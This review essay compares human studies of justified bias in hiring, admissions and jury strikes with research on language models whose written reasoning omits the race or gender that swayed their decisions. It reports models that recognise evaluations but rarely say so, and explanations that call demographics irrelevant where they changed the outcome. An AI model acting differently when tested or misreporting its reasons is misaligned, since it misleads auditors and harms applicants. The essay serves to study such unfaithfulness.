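Some of the added details, such as membership of a robotics club, might reasonably count in a candidate's favour. But when the researchers varied only the languages, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tested. The models may have treated Mandarin as useful in a mostly Chinese country, although the researchers had excluded jobs that required a particular language.

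Women had no general advantage in the Singapore study. In the separate scores, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. Post-training may teach models to favour women and minorities when a name or label identifies them, but have less effect when the only clue is a hobby. When asked, though, the models could nearly always identify the candidate's gender and ethnicity from such clues. The study changed both the country and the kind of cue, so we can't tell which mattered, though repeating it with American résumés would help separate the two.

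Results from India also differ from the American ones. The Register (2025) reported on a study in which mid-sized open models chose between equally qualified men and women for 332,044 Indian job advertisements and tended to favour men.

The wording of a job advertisement can affect how models score the same candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that six small models gave women lower scores for jobs whose advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". More cooperative language partly reversed the penalty. The job titles changed along with the wording, so the models may also have been responding to stereotypes about who does which job. Rozado's hiring study also suggests this, because the models' preference for women was stronger in professions that employ more women.

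Averages for race and gender can hide a penalty for a particular combination of the two. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which five leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Wang and colleagues looked for such combined effects and found none that were statistically significant.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, gave three small open models 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that signalled race and gender, and found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups. This result is weak evidence that the models treated everyone alike. If each model judged every résumé once per group, and a tenth of the decisions differed between two groups, the margin of error for the gap in their hiring rates would be about six percentage points, twice the largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' study.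 One of the three models also accepted about 95% of candidates, which left little room for a difference to appear.

Fuentes and Mueller also examined the models' internal calculations and found a pattern of activity associated with expertise. Its strength varied with the candidate's race and gender. When they strengthened the pattern, one model's hiring rate rose from 50% to 75%. So the names affected something inside the models that can influence hiring, even though the experiment detected no effect on the decisions.

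### Models that suspect a test

The employers in Boston and Chicago didn't know they were part of an experiment. A model that is given two tidy résumés and told to answer "1" or "2" has more reason to suspect that it is being tested, and recent models often do. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

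Models don't always mention such suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Newer models aren't always more suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

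These figures don't come from hiring audits, and the models in those audits are mostly older. But if a model tries harder to appear fair when it suspects a test, an audit may miss biases that would affect real applicants. The preference for women and Black candidates might be partly a response to being tested. We can't tell from Gao and colleagues' results, because their models gave one-word answers and couldn't mention any suspicion.

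Test results are misleading when a model distinguishes fictitious applicants from real ones and treats them differently. A model that often classifies fictitious applications as a test isn't necessarily doing this, because it may also classify real applications as a test and treat them the same way.

More realistic prompts might reduce suspicion. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that realistic details about the employer brought out biases that simpler prompts had not. But these details also change the job the model is hiring for, so suspicion may not explain the difference. Sending matched applications through a screening system that a company already uses would be closer to the human experiments, because the model would receive them in the same form as everyone else's.

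## Laboratory experiments in which people justify biased choices

Field experiments show how employers' decisions change with an applicant's name, but employers rarely have to explain those decisions. In the laboratory, psychologists give some participants a choice between two people, give other participants the same choice with the race or gender of the two swapped, and ask everyone to explain their choice. This is the closest human parallel to the loan experiment, because the researchers have both the choice and the reason given for it.

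### Qualifications that gain and lose importance

In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) describe six studies of this kind on hiring and college admissions. They use "casuistry" to mean specious reasoning that makes a questionable choice look acceptable. In one study, participants hiring for a construction company chose between a candidate with more education and one with more experience. About three-quarters chose the better-educated candidate when that candidate was a man, but fewer than half did when that candidate was a woman. Participants also ranked education as less important when the woman had more of it.

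Each candidate was ahead on one qualification, so participants could reasonably defend either choice. If one candidate had been better at everything, anyone who chose the other would have struggled to explain it. A participant who said that experience counts for more on a building site may well have been right. The bias shows only in the comparison between the two randomly assigned groups.

*Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) tested whether people who prefer a man see different strengths in him than in a woman with the same record. In the first study, participants assessed an applicant for police chief, called either Michael or Michelle. Some read that the applicant was streetwise but had little formal education, and others read the reverse. Participants didn't think Michael was more streetwise or better educated than Michelle when the descriptions matched. Instead, they changed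 their view of the job, rating education as more important when Michael had it than when he lacked it. They didn't do this for Michelle.

The second study used a professorship in women's studies, a job for which participants preferred a woman. This time they adjusted the requirements to suit the female applicant. In a third study, the bias disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender. This suggests that the shifting criteria helped produce the decision and did not just justify it afterwards.

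Uhlmann and Cohen also asked participants how objective they had been. Those who felt most objective tended to show the most bias, so an employer's confidence in having been fair is not evidence of fairness. A criterion that fits the preferred candidate may make the choice feel like a simple application of the rules, or people who are sure of their objectivity may not bother to check their judgment.

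In *Processes in Racial Discrimination* (Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner, 2002), white participants judged Black and white applicants to a university. Some applicants had strong school grades and test scores, some were weak on both, and some were strong on only one. Race made little difference when applicants were strong on both or weak on both. When the credentials were mixed, participants who scored higher on a measure of prejudice recommended Black applicants less strongly than other participants did, and tended to give more weight to whichever credential the Black applicant was weaker on.

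This suggests that biased weighing is more likely when a record is mixed than when it is plainly good or bad, because a person can emphasise either the strengths or the weaknesses. The application in the loan experiment was mixed, since it contained things in the applicant's favour as well as the debt ratio.

### Neutral reasons for favouring Black applicants

Not all of these participants were biased against the minority. In the college-admission studies by Norton, Vandello and Darley, participants tended to choose the Black applicant, and they exaggerated the importance of whatever that applicant was better at. Some participants in the study by Hodson and colleagues did the same. *Racial Neutrality and Racial Paralysis*, by Norton, Mason and colleagues, reports that white participants who favoured Black candidates cited non-racial criteria just as much as those who favoured white candidates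 did.

This fits poorly with the idea that people give neutral reasons to hide prejudice. Many American universities at the time openly endorsed picking Black applicants to make up for past disadvantage, yet these students still talked about grades. They seem to have avoided admitting that they had used race, even to favor a Black applicant.

Most of the post-trained models in the hiring audits favoured Black candidates, unlike the employers in Boston and Chicago. The models are more like these students, who chose on paper, had no stake in the outcome and probably guessed that somebody would look at their answers.

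People may prefer not to choose between races if they are allowed to decline. Norton, Mason and colleagues showed 107 white undergraduates photographs of two faces. Some were asked which person had committed a violent assault, and others which would do better at college, but everyone could tick a box for "no gut feeling" instead. In the assault task, 80% chose between two white faces, but only 52% chose between a white face and a Black one. In the college task, about 85% chose when both faces were white or both were Black, and 55% chose when the races differed. When shown one face of each race, more participants picked the Black face than the white one in both tasks, as the better student (45% against 10%) and as the criminal (35% against 17%).

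When an experiment forces participants to choose between two candidates, some of the bias it measures may come from people who would rather not have chosen, and who in real life would have asked for more information or a second opinion.

### The Batson rule and the mock prosecutors

American courts have a procedure that depends on people explaining such choices truthfully. Before a trial, lawyers question potential jurors. A lawyer can ask the judge to remove someone for a stated cause, such as obvious bias, and can also use a limited number of peremptory challenges, or strikes, to remove people without giving a reason.

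In *Batson v. Kentucky*, a prosecutor used four of his six strikes to remove all four Black people from the panel, and an all-white jury then convicted a Black man of burglary. *Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Race-Based Peremptory Challenges* (Kennard, 2011) explains that earlier precedent would have required the defendant to show that the state had removed Black jurors in other trials as well as his own. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the strikes in his own trial could be enough.

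Under the Batson rule, the side that objects to a strike must first point to something that suggests discrimination. In the D.C. Court of Appeals' *Smith v. United States* (2026), for example, the defendant complained that the government had struck every nonwhite person on the panel. The lawyer who made the strikes must then give a reason other than race. Finally, the judge decides whether that reason is genuine or a pretext, which *Bacote Expert Report* (Coward, 2024) describes as a reason that masks an unlawful motive. Later rulings extended the rule to defence lawyers and to strikes based on gender. Judges still disagree about the rule. In June 2026, The Charlotte Post's *Supreme Court ruling a win for colorblind jury selection* (2026) reported a 5–4 decision in a Mississippi case.

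Morrison points out in *Negotiating peremptory challenges* that the reason given at the second step need not be persuasive or even plausible. The rule therefore works only if judges can tell true reasons from false ones.

Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, tested whether a prospective juror's race affects strikes and whether that effect shows in the reasons people give. College students, advanced law students and practising attorneys each played the prosecutor in the trial of a Black man for robbery and aggravated assault. They had one strike left and had to use it on one of two men. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct. The other distrusted statistics, which was a drawback because the case rested heavily on DNA evidence. In one version the journalist was Black and the sceptic white, and in the other their races were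 reversed.

Morrison gives the results:

| Version | Struck the journalist | Struck the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Black journalist, white sceptic | 77% | 23% |
| White journalist, Black sceptic | 53% | 47% |

Each participant had to strike exactly one man, so the two columns show the same effect. Swapping the men's races shifted 24 of every 100 strikes from one man to the other. If we assume that race never made anyone less willing to strike a Black juror, 53 of the 77 strikes against the Black journalist would have happened even if he had been white, and the other 24, a little under a third, depended on race. Under the same assumption, 24 of the 47 strikes against the Black sceptic, about half, depended on race.

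Yet 96% of participants said that their main reason was the journalist's experience with police misconduct or the sceptic's view of statistics. Many were probably right, since the stated reason may have been enough by itself for perhaps half to two-thirds of those who struck the Black man. A judge could not identify the others, because they gave the same sensible explanation.

That is a serious problem for the Batson rule, which asks lawyers for a neutral reason, something nearly everyone can supply. But a real trial would give judges more evidence than the experiment, which involved a single strike. A judge may see a dozen strikes and can compare the people a lawyer removed with those who stayed. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), prosecutors had excluded ten of the eleven Black members of the jury pool. DeCamp and DeCamp's *It's Still About Race* describes how side-by-side comparisons revealed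 that the prosecutors could have struck white people for similar reasons and had chosen not to. This is much like comparing what an employer told Joe with what he told Kevin in the New York audit. However, it requires a white juror who gave similar answers, and a lawyer choosing between a journalist and a statistics sceptic leaves no such juror for comparison.

### Replications and a reversal

*Racial Bias in Jury Selection Hurts Mock Jurors, Not Just Defendants* (Abramowitz and Douglass, 2023) repeated the basic experiment with 298 participants. Again, people playing the prosecutor were more likely to exclude the Black juror and gave race-neutral reasons. The effect may be smaller than the original one. Abramowitz's thesis, *The Influence of Racial Bias on Jury Selection*, seems to cover the same experiment with a slightly larger sample. There, Abramowitz reports that participants were only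 "slightly more likely" to exclude the Black juror.

The pattern also appears with gender. In Norton, Sommers and Brauner (2007), *Bias in jury selection*, mock prosecutors struck female jurors more often than male jurors and justified their choices with information unrelated to gender.

Kennard got the opposite result on race. She recruited 171 working prosecutors and adapted the two juror profiles from Sommers and Norton. One man was a journalist who wrote about criminal trials, and the other was an advertising executive who distrusted statistics. The defendant was again Black, but the prosecutors struck the journalist more often when he was white (80%) than when he was Black (67%). They had to strike one of the two, so they also struck the executive more often when he was white.

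The prosecutors may have held back from striking Black jurors because they worried about how it would look. They struck the advertising executive less often when he was Black, even though they rated him as more sympathetic to the defence, which should have led them to strike him more. *Race Conscious Jury Selection*, which draws on interviews with 133 federal prosecutors, found that many chose their strikes partly to protect their reputation for integrity. An online study that shows a prosecutor one Black and one white juror probably brings this worry to mind, as does an explicit warning. But in Kennard's study, a warning about Batson, the rule against striking jurors because of their race, unexpectedly made prosecutors more willing to strike a Black man. The share who struck the Black journalist rose from 55% without the warning to 78% with it, while the share who struck the white journalist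 fell from 82% to 78%, which closed the racial gap almost entirely.

Two problems weaken these figures. In the group that received no warning, 51% later said they had received one, perhaps because the study had since asked them to answer an imaginary Batson challenge. The two jurors were also badly matched. Prosecutors struck the journalist nearly three times as often as the executive overall, and a juror's distrust of statistics would hardly matter in a case about a locker-room assault.

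Records of real trials show a gap in the same direction as the one Sommers and Norton found. In *Report on North Carolina Jury Selection Study*, O'Brien and Grosso (2023) examined 176 death-penalty proceedings from 1985 to 2011. After they allowed for other relevant characteristics, the odds that prosecutors would strike a potential juror were 2.61 times as high if that person was Black. They also cite a study of 317 capital trials in Philadelphia, where prosecutors struck 51% of the Black jurors they could have struck and 26% of comparable jurors of other races. DeCamp and DeCamp matched jurors in Mississippi trials on other measured characteristics and found prosecutors 4.51 times as likely to strike the Black ones. None of these studies could change a juror's race while holding everything else fixed, as an experiment can. Black and white jurors may have differed in manner, or in answers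 that the transcripts don't capture well. But the gaps are large and appear in several states, and the experiments show that race alone can produce a gap in the same direction.

The hiring and admissions studies have had less support from real decisions. They date from 2002 to 2005 and relied heavily on university students, who don't make such decisions in real life. Preferences may also have changed since then. Employers in recent field experiments call women back slightly more often than men, so today's participants might not favour Michael over Michelle for police chief. But people could easily still fit the criteria to the candidate they favour, even if that candidate is now a different one. In Uhlmann and Cohen's first two studies, participants did this for a man in one job and a woman in another.

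### Fooling others or themselves

Norton, Vandello and Darley hold that casuistry makes people appear unbiased both to others and to themselves. It could fool others because each explanation is reasonable when read alone. It is harder to show that people fool themselves, because a participant who knows that race mattered but doesn't say so writes the same explanation as one who is unaware of it.

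Most participants had little reason to lie, since nobody would overrule their choice or punish them for it. Sommers and Norton concluded that people are reluctant to admit the influence of race even when they have never heard of the Batson rule. But there are signs that participants wanted to look decent in front of the researcher, which is also a motive. When Norton, Mason and colleagues asked students to explain their answers in the college task, those who had seen one white and one Black face wrote about 19 words on average, compared with 12 for those who had seen two white faces. Some of the longer answers presumably came from students explaining why they had refused to choose, but they were still taking more trouble over a question that touched on race.

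The ratings of objectivity in Uhlmann and Cohen's study are better evidence of self-deception. We might expect people who knowingly favoured a man to feel at least slightly less objective than the rest, but the most biased participants rated themselves as more objective. However, these ratings are also statements to a researcher, and anyone hiding a preference for men would be unlikely to reveal it by admitting to a lack of objectivity.

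Warnings have given mixed results. Abramowitz and Douglass found that telling participants not to use race eliminated its effect on their choices. In the gender experiments by Norton, Sommers and Brauner, an explicit instruction did not eliminate the bias, and participants wrote more elaborate justifications. If a warning works, people can correct for the bias once they think of it, but they may not have noticed it before. Participants who only write longer justifications after a warning could be lying more carefully, or they could be sincerely searching harder for a reason and finding one.

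Lawyers, unlike students, have an obvious reason to lie. A prosecutor who admits to striking a juror because of race loses the strike. David Baldus, who led the Philadelphia study, concluded that lawyers on both sides regard discrimination by race and gender as a rational and even ethical way to serve their clients. Morrison quotes a trial lawyer who admits that "pretext is the name of the game". None of Kennard's 171 prosecutors gave race as a reason for a strike, but she had asked them what they would say to a judge, so we can learn little about their self-knowledge from their answers.

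Some lawyers may still be sincere. In his separate opinion in *Batson*, Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that unconscious racism could lead a prosecutor to see a Black juror as "sullen" or "distant" when he would not have seen a white juror who behaved identically that way. Such a prosecutor gives a neutral reason that he believes and that played a part in his decision, but he saw the juror that way because of race.

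The same neutral explanation could be a lie when a seasoned prosecutor gives it and a confabulation when a student does, and averages over a whole sample can't distinguish the two. Researchers could test for the difference by asking participants in private to guess how a group of similar people had chosen when the races were swapped, and paying them for accurate guesses. Participants who knew that race had affected their own choice should expect the others to choose differently. Those who believed their own explanation should expect the journalist to be removed just as often, whatever his race.

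## What models write when a name changes their decision

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues asked language models questions about two people who differed in a trait such as race or age, without giving the information needed to answer. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' chains of thought often justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the trait that had influenced them.

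*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a simple example of this kind of test. GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and over 100 trials it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the genders were swapped, it preferred the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age but never gender. One explanation treated the older woman's age as an advantage because it suggested experience, although the model had usually rejected the man when he was 54.

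### Hiring with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen real résumés for IT jobs under different names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. When the prompts were short and generic, the warnings led the models to treat the groups almost equally. The gaps returned when the researchers added the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Averaged over the four warnings, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points, consistently favouring Black candidates and women.

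Meta's careers page includes passages about bringing together people from varied backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the gaps. But the gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted those passages. Another possible explanation is that the longer prompts made the models stricter. With the simple prompts, four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, which left little room for a gap. With the realistic prompts, they accepted between 40% and 83%, so more candidates were near the borderline, where a small preference can change the outcome.

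Asking for reasoning sometimes removed the bias. When GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given Meta's details and answered only "yes" or "no", they favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. When they had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first, the researchers could no longer measure a gap. The gap returned when the prompt added that only candidates in the top 10% should get an interview. (Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone under this instruction, so the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.) In the Singapore résumé study, Tan and colleagues found no clear change in average bias across 18 models when they asked for a rationale.

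Karvonen and Marks then searched the reasoning from the conditions where the models were biased for any mention of race or gender, and had GPT-4o review it as well. They found none. That isn't very surprising, since explanations of one or two sentences only have room for the main points. Their test of Claude Sonnet 4 is more telling because it used longer reasoning, which Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The researchers loosened the competitive instruction so that the model accepted 39% of candidates, and it then chose Black candidates and women 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the name changed the decision on 63 résumés, and none of the reasoning about them mentioned race or gender.

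In one pair, the same résumé appeared once under the name Tamika Williams and once under Todd Baker. It described about 20 years of IT work, mostly in the military, and a degree in electrical engineering. In both responses, the model listed the military background and the unpolished format as concerns. It decided that Tamika's skills were transferable and that she deserved an interview "despite some format issues". For Todd, it gave the outdated format and the military experience as reasons he might not be among the best applicants. The two names differ in both race and gender, so the pair can't show which one mattered, if either did.

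Finding no mentions in 63 cases is consistent with a true mention rate of up to about 5%. Some of the flips were probably due to chance, and in those cases the model was right to leave out race and gender. But a gap of 10 points is too large for chance to explain all the flips.

The models may have left race out of their explanations partly because of the warnings. After an instruction that race must not influence the decision, any mention of it would look like an admission of breaking the rules. Luo and colleagues found a similar effect when they added hints to multiple-choice questions. Each hint was a remark in which the user leaned towards one answer. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B credited it 23% of the time and Gemma 4 12B 12% of the time, adjusted for chance. When the researchers also told the models to ignore the user's opinion, the models credited the hint in only 2%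 and 0% of the answers it still changed. So telling a model to disregard something can keep it out of the explanation even when it still affects the answer.

Some evidence suggests that the models were processing race and gender without writing about them. Karvonen and Marks nearly eliminated the gaps in open models by editing the internal representations of these traits. In a separate, exploratory analysis, they found activity related to race or gender in the models' later stages of calculation while the models were writing neutral reasoning. They drew no strong conclusions from this analysis because they had examined few models and could have run it in many ways.

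They also suggest that the type of task matters. A model may need to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, and when it does, its reasoning has to contain much of what led to the answer. But the yes-or-no experiments showed that a model can judge a résumé without writing anything, so any reasoning it does write can omit the deciding factor.

### Testing for an unverbalized bias

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to look for effects of race and gender. Arcuschin and colleagues instead built an automatic procedure that proposes possible influences on a model's decisions, tests them and checks whether the model cites them. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if it shifts decisions in one direction and the model rarely cites it as a justification.

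The formal definition starts with pairs of applications. For each original application, there is one version with more of the factor and one with less. Let D⁺ be the set of pairs in which the model accepts only the first version, and D⁻ the set in which it accepts only the second. Together they contain all the flipped pairs. McNemar's test asks whether the flips are too lopsided to be chance:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|D^+|-|D^-|)^2}{|D^+|+|D^-|}$$

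The statistic leaves out pairs in which both versions get the same decision, because they give no evidence of which version the model favors. It gets smaller as the remaining pairs get closer to an even split between the two directions.

The other condition concerns the written reasoning. Let V be 1 if the model cites the factor as a justification in either response to a pair, and 0 if it doesn't. The average of V over the flipped pairs must be no more than a chosen limit, which the researchers set at 30%:

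$$\frac{1}{|D^+\cup D^-|}\sum_{D^+\cup D^-}V\leq 0.3$$

Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs of applications, each with one Black name and one white name. It accepts only the Black applicant in 70 pairs and only the white applicant in 40, and it cites race in 14 of these 110 flipped pairs. The results are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on acceptance | (70 − 40) / 1,000 | 3 percentage points |
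| McNemar's statistic | (70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) | 8.18 |
| Citation rate | 14 / 110 | 12.7% |

If race made no difference, a statistic this large would turn up about 0.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.004). That would normally be convincing in a study of one factor, but Arcuschin and colleagues tested many. If they tested 90 factors that had no effect and accepted anything below the usual limit of 5%, they would expect four or five false discoveries. They therefore divided the limit by the number of factors tested (the Bonferroni correction). For 90 factors, the limit becomes about 0.056%, and the example's 0.4% is too high to meet it. With 110 flips, the split would have to be at least 74 to 36.

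The 30% limit is harder to interpret, because a model that cited race every time it caused a flip could still fall below it. In the example, if chance flips are equally common in both directions, race caused only about 30 of the 110 flips. A model that cited race in exactly those 30 pairs would cite it in 27% of flips, and the procedure would still report an unverbalized bias.

The same reasoning applies to Claude Sonnet 4's 12.4% citation rate for religion. The surplus was about 92 flips out of roughly 350. A fully open model would therefore have cited religion in 13% of the responses to flipped pairs if it mentioned religion in one response per pair where it mattered, and in 26% if it mentioned it in both. So the model may not have been very far from full openness about religion. The evidence that it left out ethnicity is much clearer. It approved loans for minority applicants 6 points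 more often, and the published figures imply a surplus of about 89 flips out of roughly 150. A fully open model would have cited ethnicity in 30 to 60% of responses to flipped pairs, but the reported rate was 1.7%.

In one of the ethnicity pairs, a 55-year-old janitor called Andre Thompson reports an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan. It is reasonable to suspect fraud at that income, but hard to justify doing so in only one of the two cases.

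### Finding and checking the biases

The procedure first sorts the applications for a task into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 applications and proposes factors that might sway a biased person. It doesn't see the tested model's decisions, so it can't base its proposals on them.

Another model then writes the two versions of each application, but it is hard to change only one factor. In one attempt to vary a school's prestige, the candidate had a bachelor's degree from Harvard in one version and a shorter associate degree from a community college in the other. A preference for the first could reflect the level of the degree instead of the school's prestige. A third model checked for such problems and eliminated 235 of 556 proposed factors.

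The procedure first drops any factor that the tested model cites in more than 30% of its responses to the original applications. It tests the remaining factors on larger samples at each stage, and stops early if the evidence is already strong or a significant result has become very unlikely. The limits for stopping are strictest at the beginning, when a few decisions that changed by chance could mislead. Stopping early saves about a third of the cost.

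Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to seven models and three tasks: 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They found 52 unverbalized biases, with effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and an average of 3.4. Leaving out Grok 4.1 Fast, the models showed 22 gender biases, all in favour of women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all in favour of minorities. Grok's three followed the same pattern, which matches most of the American hiring audits.

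These 43 findings aren't all independent, because the procedure often tested one preference in several ways, for example by changing a first name in one test and a pronoun in another. It found three gender biases for GPT-4.1 in hiring alone, which may all come from the same tendency.

About a third of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, although they passed the strict significance test. This is because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method meant for two separate samples. The significance test was McNemar's, which accounts for the pairing and can therefore detect smaller differences.

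The effects in hiring were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found with résumés from the same collection. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that their models always wrote out their reasoning, which may reduce bias. Their method also discards any factor that the models cite often, and models may be more likely to cite a factor when its effect is large. So the average of 3.4 points covers only the biases that models leave out of their reasoning.

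The citation rates depend on another model, GPT-5-mini, which decides whether each response cites a factor. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 100 responses. They agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.74 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5-mini matched their joint verdict 84% of the time. It more often counted a citation that wasn't there than missed a real one, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower than reported. Annotators from outside the project would have made this a stronger check.

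The choice of a 30% limit made little difference, because models tended to cite a factor either often or hardly ever. Only 11% of the rates on the original applications fell between 20% and 40%.

The researchers also planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by adding instructions to favour certain loan applicants. In 40 tests they told the model to hide the preference, and in another 40 to state it openly. The procedure detected 34 of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 of the open ones. It missed the other six hidden biases because GPT-5-mini misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the bias.

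Repeating the search gave fairly consistent results. In five runs of the loan task on a smaller Gemma model, the procedure never found a preference for a group in one run and against it in another. It found a gender bias every time but a bias towards minority ethnicities only twice, so a factor's absence from the list is weak evidence that it has no effect.

### Factors that models cite openly

Models cited most of the factors that influenced them. In one hiring example, an address in the employer's city instead of a distant country raised the acceptance rate by 20 points, and the model cited location in every flipped case. A stated willingness to learn raised it by 18 points, and the model always cited that too. On the loan task, 99 factors significantly affected the decisions of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and it cited 96 of them often enough to exceed the limit. The 99 factors included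 ordinary considerations such as income and debt, so this 97% is not the share of its prejudices that the model disclosed.

Models sometimes cited a factor often in one task but rarely in another. In a hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of responses. In the loan task, Gemma 3 12B approved applicants with flawless English 3.5 points more often than those who made grammatical errors, but cited their English only 1% of the time. Models may have learned to cite a factor when people would accept it as a reason, and communication skills are a more acceptable reason to hire someone than grammar is to refuse them a loan. The much larger effect in hiring could also explain why English was cited more often there.

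Grok 4.1 Fast, made by xAI, often mentioned applicants' demographics when other models did not. On the original university applications, it cited perceived minority status in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1 and 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. It guessed applicants' backgrounds from their names and wrote that the likely minority status of one applicant, Shanice, "adds diversity value". In the laboratory studies, the white students who favoured Black applicants had talked about grades instead.

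Grok's openness only partly explains why it had few unverbalized biases. Arcuschin and colleagues list 30 factors that were unverbalized biases in at least one other model, and 27 of them were not on Grok's list. Ten were missing because Grok mentioned them, and the other 17 because their effect on its decisions wasn't significant. The three unverbalized biases Grok did have were two in favour of Black-sounding names in hiring and one in favour of women in lending.

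These results also don't show that minority status affected Grok's admissions decisions. Grok cited minority status so often on the original applications that the procedure dropped it before measuring its effect. GPT-4.1 rarely mentioned it but admitted minority applicants 2.6 points more often. Grok may have had the same preference and stated it, or it may have praised diversity without minority status changing many of its decisions.

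### Mentioning a trait without admitting its influence

A model can mention a trait in its reasoning without saying how the trait affected its decision. In the simplest case, it summarizes an application and repeats the applicant's gender along with everything else on the form. Arcuschin and colleagues don't count this as citing the trait, although their detector sometimes did.

Under the formal definition, a mention of a trait counts towards the citation rate even if the model dismisses the trait as irrelevant, and such mentions can keep the bias off the list. In loan decisions, for example, Grok sometimes described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a statement appears in a pair that flipped because of the applicant's race, it is false, and an auditor who believed it would be worse off than one who read nothing about race. A high citation rate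 therefore shows that the model often mentioned the trait, but not that it said the trait influenced its decision.

A model can also credit the wrong aspect of a trait. QwQ-32B, the model that favoured Spanish speakers, approved one for the IT job and cited the candidate's bilingualism as useful for global outreach. If the model valued languages in general, French and German should have helped too. In a follow-up test of four other models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had average effects close to zero. This suggests that the models may have been responding partly to an ethnic association. The evidence is tentative because the follow-up used only 200 pairs per language and none of the effects passed the full procedure.

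To acknowledge the influence, a model would have to write that the trait counted for or against the applicant, as Grok does in its remark about diversity. But that remark would be misleading if Grok would have admitted Shanice under any name. Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that affected the answer, and unsound if it credits something that didn't.

### Newer reasoning models

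In an earlier study that Arcuschin and colleagues cite, models trained to reason at length acknowledged the influence of artificial hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, 59% of the time, compared with 7% for ordinary models. Arcuschin and colleagues found no similar improvement for biases that nobody had planted when they compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model but lacks the additional reasoning training. Each model had three unverbalized biases on the loan task, and their explanations included almost identical shares of the factors that influenced them, 97.0% and 97.2%.

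Luo and colleagues used Turpin's questions to test three newer open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 12B. One question describes two women at a conference, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and asks which woman knew her material. For every detail in a question, the researchers measured how much changing it affected the answers and how often the explanations gave it as a reason. They calculated the correlation between the two, which would be 1 if the models gave details as reasons exactly in proportion to their influence. The correlations were 0.78, 0.73 and 0.62 for the three models, compared with only 0.27 and 0.34 for the two models tested in the hint experiment.

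This is better than Turpin's results suggest, but it doesn't show that the models disclosed the influence of demographic traits. The questions also mention behaviour, such as answering confidently or taking notes. A model could score well by relying on behaviour and citing it, while omitting a smaller influence of disability or race. For Qwen3.5-27B, 12 details had much more influence than the explanations implied, and 25 had much less. The explanations also did little to help another model predict the answer to a changed version of the question. They eliminated between 1% and 10% of the errors it made when it saw only the original answer.

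Longer reasoning can also create new differences in a model's decisions. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with reasoning on and off. The models read short descriptions of people and predicted whether each person had a high income, would reoffend or would default on a debt. Each description had two versions that differed only in sex or race. The prediction changed between versions in 1.7% of 41,404 pairs without reasoning and in 8.6% with it. Reasoning removed the difference in 620 pairs and created one in 3,508.

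This comes close to asking for a decision before the reasoning, which helps to distinguish biased weighing from a search for reasons after the decision. Only 68 of the 3,576 pairs that flipped with reasoning also flipped without it, so in most cases the models had not already decided differently on the two versions before reasoning. Pan and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at ten points and made the models answer. In the pairs that flipped only with reasoning, the average gap between the two versions in the probability of a "yes" grew as the reasoning continued, from 2 percentage points without reasoning to 84 at the end. For these models, the reasoning seems to have helped produce the different decisions.

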